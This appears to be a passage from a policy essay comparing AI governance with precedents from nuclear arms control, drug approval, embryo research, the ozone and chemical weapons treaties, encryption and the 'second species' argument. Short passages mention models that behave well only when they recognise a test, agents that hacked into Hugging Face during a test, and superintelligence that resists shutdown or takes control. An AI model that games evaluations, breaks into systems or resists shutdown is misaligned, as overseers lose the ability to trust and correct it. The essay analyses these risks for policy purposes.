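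Baker compares three obstacles to AI inspections with the experience of nuclear arms control. Companies and armies will fear that inspectors could steal secrets, but the superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases. Baker roughly calculates that inspections would cost no more than nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only large-scale training. No AI inspectorate exists to build on, but every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the superpowers allowed inspection of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting early with a limited system that governments could expand in a crisis.

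This is a good argument against the view that verification is hopeless. It depends on engineers first developing inspection methods that are secure, affordable and able to protect secrets. It also leaves open whether governments want a treaty, and Baker thinks they are less willing to pay for verification in AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

### Are chips the new uranium?

Proposals to inspect or ration chips assume that advanced chips and large data centres are to AI what enriched uranium is to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this comparison explicitly. It argues that just as governments could limit who got the bomb by securing uranium, they could keep AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states by tracking shipments and fitting chips with software that reports their location.

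The likeness is good in some respects, but it leaves out the finished model, which consists of a file of numbers called weights.

| | Bomb material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Yes, but manufacturers sell millions a year, and chips emit no radiation | No, because copying leaves the original unchanged |
| Can outsiders see it? | Often not, since an enrichment plant can be small and underground | Yes in a large data centre, no in a small one | No |
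| Can suppliers withhold it? | Largely | Partly, since few firms make the best chips but smugglers evade the controls | Only while the developer keeps the file secret |

Electricity use shows how large the difference in visibility is. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 "separative work units", the industry's measure of enrichment effort. A modern centrifuge uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, so the total is

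5,000 × 50 = 250,000 kilowatt-hours.

That averages 29 kilowatts over a year, about as much as two dozen American homes use. The data centre that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, some 40,000 times the power of the centrifuges and enough for several hundred thousand advanced chips. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain and kept it from the public until 2009, but nobody could hide a data centre the size of Abilene's that way.

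Training frontier models the way companies do today takes more resources than building a bomb, and it is hard to hide. A gigawatt data centre with its chips costs tens of billions of dollars, which is comparable to the whole Manhattan Project in today's money, while South Africa built its six bombs for well under a billion. Some people argue that superintelligence would need fewer resources than a bomb and be easier to hide. Nobody knows what it would require, but if developers reach it by present methods, the first one will probably come from a data centre that is very hard to conceal.

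The argument is much stronger for copies of a trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a disk smaller than a phone. A single server with eight advanced chips can run it on less than 15 kilowatts, about half what the centrifuges need. One server can't do the work of a whole data centre, but it may be enough for a small group seeking help with a weapon. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

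Abilities also spread quickly. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is probably wider. Still, the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb. An agreement to limit large training runs could slow progress at the frontier, but it would not stop existing abilities from spreading unless it also covered the publication and theft of model weights.

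### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can restrain each other without a treaty. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, which was known as mutual assured destruction. They call the AI version "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that races towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the AI or uses it to dominate them, so the rivals will sabotage the project. Since every government can foresee this, none should race.

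The sabotage would start with spying, then covert interference, such as corrupting a training run so that the model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself. Putting a giant data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

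They also want rival governments to keep this standoff stable by making clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish such projects from everyday AI services. They point to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences, and so agreed to remain vulnerable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is less confident, and objects that this kind of deterrence risks military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

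The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the retaliation comes after it. In the AI version, a government has to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's computers are doing. The closer precedent is sabotage of other countries' nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. Such attacks have had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. Stuxnet did not end Iran's uranium enrichment, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Sabotage can delay a nuclear programme, but fear of it did not persuade either government to give up.

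### The case against the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important political use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Governments can reliably keep plutonium from others, but AI has no ingredient they can restrict in this way. A single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the advantage from AI grows gradually.

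The second reason matters most to the article's conclusion. The article describes non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. One company in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using machines from one company in the Netherlands, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. If freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, countries will also have less need for the restricted chips. AI Frontiers therefore prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and warns that work on an AI version of the Agency would take effort away from more practical measures.

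Other critics in Hatz's review add that private companies lead AI development, that it moves faster than institutions can, and that no disaster has created agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Private ownership is the weakest of these objections, because companies own many of the reactors that the Agency inspects. Governments accept the duty to report and pass it on to those companies by law. They could do the same with AI developers.

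Röhrlich considers the history behind the argument from Hiroshima too simple. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and the first international nuclear authority was not created until more than a decade after 1945. The lack of an AI disaster therefore doesn't rule out a treaty, and a disaster might not produce one quickly.

Röhrlich also partly answers the critics' point about general-purpose technology. Most proliferation crises have been disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lies, though critics often assume that line is clear. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, while weapons typically need about 90%. Negotiators chose that limit, but inspectors could then measure whether Iran respected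 it. AI has no comparable measurement, so the critics still have the stronger argument on this point. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

The argument that AI's value grows by degrees is a reason not to treat all AI like a weapon. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's proposal, which covers only systems far beyond those of 2023. AI Frontiers also acknowledges that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage. But OpenAI would have difficulty defining the threshold for covered systems before someone crosses it.

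The best objection is that nobody can recall copied weights. Nuclear secrets also leaked, through Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and through the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But people who bought a design still had to produce the material, which took years and gave others a chance to notice. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order on foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, according to SiliconANGLE. The withdrawal worked only because nobody outside the company had the weights.

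Hatz defends the comparison for other reasons. It provides a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers, offers warnings from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also finds the comparison useful as a warning that unchecked competition spreads unsafe technology. These are good reasons to study the history, but they do not show that any particular institution would work for AI. Anyone who wants to copy one should also look at alternatives such as the ozone and chemical weapons treaties.

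Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks the nuclear comparison understates one danger. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. If he is right that superintelligence could do these things, AI inspectors would have to do more than check that a government is keeping its promises, which is all nuclear inspectors need to do. A government could keep every promise it had made about AI and still lose control of a system it was permitted to run.

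Browne adds that no state has an interest in anyone building something nobody can control. A ban might then be easier to negotiate than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because countries would not need a reward for giving up something they did not want. But governments would first have to believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and many see AI mainly as a source of power. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

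### Where the talks stood in November 2026

Altman and Hassabis both want the United States to lead. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would heed an American standards body. The same difficulty helped defeat Baruch's plan.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. After an earlier summit in September, Washington had announced a regular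 dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Such a channel requires much less of either side than inspection, since neither has to let the other into its data centres.

Governments at the United Nations agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Two days later, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded almost four years after Eisenhower's speech proposing it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors most of their work, took effect more than 16 years after the speech.

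## Other precedents, and how to choose among them

Aviation and nuclear technology are only two of the many precedents cited in debates about AI rules. People who want early rules also cite drug approval, a British limit on embryo research, and the treaties on ozone and chemical weapons. People who want few rules, or later ones, cite the early internet, or a Victorian law that made someone walk in front of every road locomotive with a red flag. So the answer to the fifth question, whether an equally good precedent supports a different conclusion, is nearly always yes, and the difficulty is deciding which precedent should count.

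### Drug approval

Before 1938, an American company could sell a medicine without showing the government anything first. Officials who thought a label was false had to prove it in court. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a case against a diabetes remedy made from horsetail weed. The government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller. A stricter bill stalled in Congress from 1933 until a poisonous liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, had killed 107 people, many of them children. The 1938 Act that followed required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

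In 1962 Congress went further and required evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and explicit approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies outside the United States. The FDA never approved the drug, according to *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's own history. One of its medical officers, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application under the 1938 law. Thalidomide is therefore better evidence for the old safety rule, which largely worked, than for the new effectiveness rule, which had nothing to do with deformities. But thousands of Americans had received the drug in loosely supervised trials, and the 1962 law also tightened the rules for trials.

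Drug approval works because of controlled trials, which compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. Nobody has to understand how the drug works, which makes the method attractive for AI. But a trial can miss rare side effects. If the true rate of a side effect is r, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. This is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval.

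The precedent of drug trials suggests releasing an AI model to small groups first, then larger ones, with someone independent judging the results. That would catch common failures but do much less about misuse, because patients in a trial take the drug as directed, whereas somebody who wants help with a weapon will search for the rare request that works. Drug trials also rest on the assumption that harm stays with the participants.

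The 1962 law also delayed new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had more than halved the number introduced each year, though others attributed part of the fall to a shortage of easy discoveries. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for a 60% increase in reviewing staff, and reviews became faster. Some of the delay had evidently come from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the standard itself, and an AI regulator could avoid that part by hiring enough reviewers.

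### Limits that scientists accepted in advance

In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. Her committee's 1984 report proposed making it a crime to use a human embryo in research more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. At around 14 days an embryo develops the "primitive streak", the first sign of where the body's axis will be. Warnock preferred a number of days to a stage of development because, in her words, "everyone can count up to 14", which made the limit easier to monitor, as Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains.

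The 14-day limit appeals to supporters of AI rules because it was set before anyone could reach it. Robert Edwards and his colleagues had reported growing embryos in the laboratory for five or six days in 1971, so one peer's claim that they then survived for only two, reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, is too low, but 14 days was still well out of reach. Winter's *Using human embryos in research* dates the nine-day record to 2003. In 2016 a British team reached day 13 and stopped because of the limit.

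So for more than 25 years researchers gave up almost nothing by obeying the rule. It has held them back only since 2016, and the pressure to relax it has grown. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports a British bioethicist's case for a 28-day limit. The 14-day limit has survived so far, but nobody in 1984 had invested billions in reaching day 15, whereas AI companies are already spending heavily to develop what some people want to prohibit.

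AI also lacks a unit as good as a day, since Day 14 means the same thing in every laboratory and every year. The nearest is the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A threshold of this kind needs regular revision because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, at a lower price.

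Genetic engineering is a precedent for a pause. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments under restrictions, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. Some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

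The agreement held because the community was small, the pause was temporary and little money was at stake yet. Later limits on editing human embryos had less support. As Vermeer recounts, a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had created gene-edited babies, against his country's rules. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him.

### The ozone and chemical weapons treaties

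The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took 22 years to reach 196 members. Clement-Jones (2026), in *Superintelligent AI*, wrongly told the House of Lords that every country signed it within two years. The protocol opened for signature on 16 September 1987 and had about 46 members two years later, counting the European Community, going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Timor-Leste became the 196th member on 16 September 2009, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009).

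A weaker version of the claim is true, and nearly as useful to him. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified the protocol in 1988, during the Cold War, and it took effect in January 1989. It needed ratification only by enough countries to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

Several things made this possible. Few companies produced the chemicals, and the largest expected to sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. Scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. The first cuts were modest, and governments tightened them as the evidence improved. An AI treaty could follow the same sequence, starting with the countries that host the main developers, penalising those that stay out and helping those that join late.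 But the chemical companies could sell new refrigerants that did the same job as the old ones. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence see narrower AI as the substitute, whereas the companies pursuing superintelligence want it for what narrower systems can't do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer match in one respect, because many of the chemicals that go into weapons also have ordinary uses. The treaty therefore bans chemicals by purpose, so a government may make a toxic chemical for industry or medicine, but not to poison people. Members declare their relevant sites, and inspectors visit both military and industrial ones, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes. Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, counts 193 members and only four UN member states outside the treaty.

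In July 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, in Kentucky, according to the body that enforces the convention (OPCW, 2023). Eight countries had declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* (2023) reported suspicions that Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria, all members of the convention, still had undeclared stocks. Disarmament was also easier because many armies had come to regard gas as a poor weapon against protected troops, so they gave up less than they would by renouncing advanced AI.

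Banning harmful purposes partly answers the objection that AI is too general to treat like a weapon. But such a ban restrains people who intend harm, and would not prevent a well-meaning developer from losing control of a system.

### Social media and the cost of waiting

Social media is the usual example of what happens when legislators wait. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. In between, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the platforms gained billions of users and a great deal of political influence.

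Researchers still disagree about how far social media harms teenagers, so it is hard to say how much harm the delay caused. It is also hard to say what a legislator should have banned in 2006, before the most disputed features were common. Vermeer describes the general problem, which is named after the scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear the technology has become hard to change. The social media precedent therefore supports preserving the ability to act later, for instance by giving researchers access to company data from the start, but it is weak support for any particular restriction.

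### Steamboats and meat

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed an inspection law within months, but local judges chose the inspectors and the law didn't define a safe boiler. In 1852, after further disasters, Congress required engineers to hold licences and inspectors to test boilers with pressurised water. Even so, the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far too many passengers, blew up on the Mississippi in 1865, killing well over 1,000 people. A national inspection service with uniform standards followed in 1871.

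A single scandal was enough to bring about federal meat inspection in the United States. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's packing plants, and Congress put inspectors in them the same year. The largest packers came to support the law because it would restore public confidence and taxpayers would pay the inspectors. Smaller packers found it harder to afford the other costs of complying.

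Steamboat regulation is a poor argument for waiting, since it took 33 years and thousands of deaths to get a workable system. It does show that legislators can learn from failures, provided each one is limited and leaves evidence to examine. The two sides disagree about whether AI's first serious failure will be like that.

### The red-flag law

The Locomotive Act of 1865 required any self-propelled vehicle on a British road to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing 12 tons or more, which frightened horses and had already killed people. Railway and carriage companies also lobbied for restrictions. The law made no exception for the light motor cars that appeared two decades later until 1896, when Parliament exempted them and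 allowed 14 miles an hour.

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws three lessons from a law that limited the speed of motor vehicles. The law denied the public the benefit of faster travel. It guarded against vehicles escaping their drivers, which was more likely with a horse. And because people had only seen slow vehicles, they didn't know to get out of the way when the limit rose, so more of them were hurt.

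The third lesson is the most interesting but the least well supported. The article gives no accident figures, and deaths rose with traffic in countries that had never had such a law. The law also delayed petrol cars by ten years at most, since they date from about 1886. Parliament had already dropped the flag requirement in 1878, though someone still had to walk ahead. The second lesson may even favour caution with AI, because the worry about AI agents is that they might escape the control of the people operating them.

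The law's mistake was to apply the same rule to a 12-ton engine and a one-ton car, and to keep that rule as the machines changed. An AI law could avoid this by basing the duties it imposes on measured danger and by expiring unless legislators renew it. It could also allow supervised trials, so that regulators can learn from them while the law is in force.

### The internet and encryption

The American government paid for the research behind the internet and then largely left it alone. Engineers settled the technical standards in open discussion, and in 1995 the government handed the main network to private companies. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case for letting the private sector lead. The arrangement had a drawback for the government, since the engineers' standards body once refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier. It worked because everyone gained from networks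 that could connect to each other, and because a failed experiment seldom hurt anybody. Many uses of AI are like this, but models that can help to make a weapon are an exception.

From the late 1970s the American government tried to control strong encryption by treating it as a munition and restricting its export. The restrictions probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway, and American software companies lost customers to foreign rivals. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into their products, and these were still causing security flaws decades later. By about 2000 the government had dismantled most of the controls. Anyone could copy the mathematics, and banks and shops increasingly needed it, so officials couldn't contain it.

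The encryption precedent is a strong warning against trying to restrict AI models that people can already download. It applies less to models that developers keep on their own computers, or to the chips needed to train new models, because encryption never depended on scarce hardware.

### AI as electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan presents an argument he developed with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products people build on it, and both from diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations adapt to those products. They use electricity as their model. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean unimportant. Second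 Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their thesis as saying that AI will have a gradual impact over decades and is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control. They conclude that governments should make society more resilient and avoid drastic controls on AI development.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make today's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. A reader may doubt that forecast, but a simpler reply doesn't depend on it. The speed of adoption is an average over millions of users, and it doesn't limit what a single powerful system can do. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, three years after physicists ran the first nuclear reactor and years before nuclear power lit any homes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in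 July 2026 did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a system's power depends on what people let it control, and that organisations are slow to hand over anything critical. This is a good answer for hospitals and power grids, but a weaker one for a system that can gain access by hacking. The electricity analogy is therefore a sensible guide to how AI might affect jobs and productivity, but of little use for understanding the worst case.

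Someone can reject the comparison and still accept the policy. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that it doesn't follow from AI's gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, but thinks the policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

### Choosing the precedent often settles the conclusion

Suppose a legislator asks whether companies should need permission to release a frontier model. The history of drug regulation suggests that they should, while the history of the internet favors letting them release models freely. The history of steamboats suggests that a permission requirement will come eventually, after some deaths. The red-flag law suggests waiting until the technology is more stable. Each history can be accurate, so the legislator's answer depends on which one they choose.

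Published lists of precedents have the same problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) draws on medicines, food, finance and transport, all closely regulated, and presents regulation as something that enables innovation. AEI chooses the red-flag law and European telecoms rules, both of which it considers failures, and advises against a rush to regulate. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a reader could guess the advice from either list alone.

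A better way is to start with the harm and ask who would be hurt, through whose actions, and whether we could recover from the first case. We can then look for a precedent in which a rule reduced that kind of harm, and one in which a similar rule failed. Vermeer does something similar when he sorts AI by its risks and the resources it needs. He would consider the internet as a model for AI that poses little risk, and genetic engineering as a model for AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous. The table below sorts by type of harm.

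| Risk | Closest precedents | What they suggest for AI | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product failure: a system harms people in ordinary use | Drug approval, aviation's incident reports | Staged release, independent review, monitoring afterwards | Developers replace models faster than long trials can run |
| Misuse: someone uses AI to build a weapon or attack a network | Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban harmful purposes, and control access to the most dangerous abilities | People can copy a model, as they copied encryption |
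| Loss of control: a system acts against its developer's wishes | The genetic engineering pause, nuclear licensing | Stop at an agreed point until experts accept the containment | Microbes and reactors don't plan, and AI experts disagree about the danger |
| Spread across borders: one country's restraint fails because others carry on | Montreal Protocol, missile treaties | Start with the main producers, penalise outsiders, tighten later | No agreed substitute, and little that inspectors can measure |
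| Slow harm to society | Social media | Access to company data, and laws that legislators must revisit | Effects are hard to separate from other causes |
| Little risk beyond ordinary mistakes | Early internet, electricity | Open standards and existing regulators | The same general model may also have dangerous uses |

A bill that deals with several risks needs several precedents. If its sponsor defends compulsory testing by pointing to drug approval, that precedent supports the parts about product failure, but the sponsor still needs another argument for the parts about misuse.

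Starting from the risk can also turn up precedents outside the usual lists. One worry about AI is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions whenever the software detected a test. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and an AI regulator should likewise check how models behave in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheat on purpose, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. A model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and none of the regulators in these precedents had to deal with a product like that.

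## AI as a second intelligent species

The precedents so far are cases in which people regulated something they made or did. The second species argument is that AI could take over from humans as humans did from other animals. That analogy includes no regulator and no rule that AI policy could copy.

### From Butler to Carlsmith

The comparison is much older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a young sheep farmer named Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, about the evolution of machines. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, argued that humans were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. Butler wrote that machines improved because people kept the useful ones, much as natural selection keeps the fitter animals, and that humans would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are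 to humans. He expected the machines to be kind, since they would still need people to feed, repair and build them, but he still urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

The letter is partly a joke, and in it Butler admires a pocket watch as a "little animal". He returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a country that has destroyed its modern machinery. A passage in the novel warns of people being "gradually superseded by our own creatures".

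The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the subject in two radio talks. In *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, Turing (1951) remarked that a thinking machine might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" He thought people would feel humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines in their place by turning off the power at the right moments, just as they would if pigs or rats overtook them. Turing raised this while discussing "irrational" reasons for disliking the idea of thinking machines, but he also said it could certainly give us anxiety.

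In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One of them, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn to tame owls. The leader replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that taming can wait. Most of the flock flies off to search, while two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming and find it difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends. The fable is mainly about whether anyone will know how to control a powerful AI before someone builds it.

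In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called his version of this analogy the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

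The phrase "second species" comes from Ngo (2020). *AGI safety from first principles* defends the argument at length. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much shorter version in *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024), under the heading "When species meet". His only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this very far from airtight logic, but likes it as an "intuition pump", a simple picture that prompts a judgement.

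### The argument in steps

A fuller version appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It comes to this:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
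3. AI will become that species.

The analogy is used to argue that humans will lose control to AI and that this will be a disaster. These are separate claims. Gorillas lost control of their future long ago, but the number of mountain gorillas has risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. Few people would choose to be in the gorillas' position, but how bad it is depends on what the stronger species wants.

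What the stronger species wants is missing from the three steps. The argument needs at least four premises that its short versions leave unstated:

- Intelligence gave humans their power, rather than culture, numbers or institutions.
- AI will have goals of its own.
- Those goals will conflict with ours.
- AI systems will act as one group.

Ngo makes the two premises about goals explicit. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, that people won't want those goals, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

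### Did intelligence give humans their power?

More intelligent species do not reliably dominate less intelligent ones. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Noema, 2023) adds a case from the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago. The spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than a plant. The analogy rests on the single case of human dominance, so it matters a great deal why humans came to dominate.

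Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributes Bob's advantage to the discoveries of millions of people before him, and to banks, markets and the internet, which let him cooperate with strangers. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, which supports her explanation.

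Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and modern humans cannot arise again. Humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no accumulated technology to a great deal of it. He calls these zero-to-one steps and thinks that later improvements, however large, only extend what already exists. AI would therefore not be as incomprehensible to us as our politics is to a chimpanzee, because we can already use physics, economics and game theory to reason about it.

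This is a good answer to the claim that we could understand nothing about a superintelligence, but a weaker one to the claim that we could lose control to it, because people can understand their conquerors quite well. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the ruler of an Inca empire of perhaps ten million people. Differences that Vinding would call merely quantitative were enough for the Spaniards to defeat members of their own species. The Spaniards had steel, horses and experience of earlier conquests, and disease and civil war had already weakened the empire.

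AI can also acquire culture. Developers train models on a large share of what people have written, so a new model doesn't start where Alice did. Grace accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which would leave them at least as well placed to compete as the simple story about intelligence suggests. The machines Turing imagined, which would never die and would learn by talking to each other, had the same advantage.

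Her objection has more force against the idea that one slightly superhuman system could quickly outdo everybody. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, did not shorten it to an afternoon. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not have done so either. But a developer can run many copies of a model. If a data centre has 400,000 advanced chips and each copy needs eight, it can run

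400,000 ÷ 8 = 50,000 copies,

and each copy can work on many tasks at once. How much work the copies could do, and how much of it anyone would direct towards gaining power, are questions of fact that the comparison with gorillas cannot answer. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that even a million times as many workers on better software would soon run short of other things, such as hardware and energy. That is a reason to expect slower growth, though not a reason to think that AI would stop short of overtaking us.

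Vinding also doubts that AI could be much better than the best humans, at least in some fields. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. On that estimate, Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But by the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores fewer than two points in 100 games, so in a contest even a relatively small gap can mean losing almost every time. Nobody knows how far AI could surpass the best humans in persuasion or strategy, where, unlike in chess, luck and missing information limit what even a perfect player could do.

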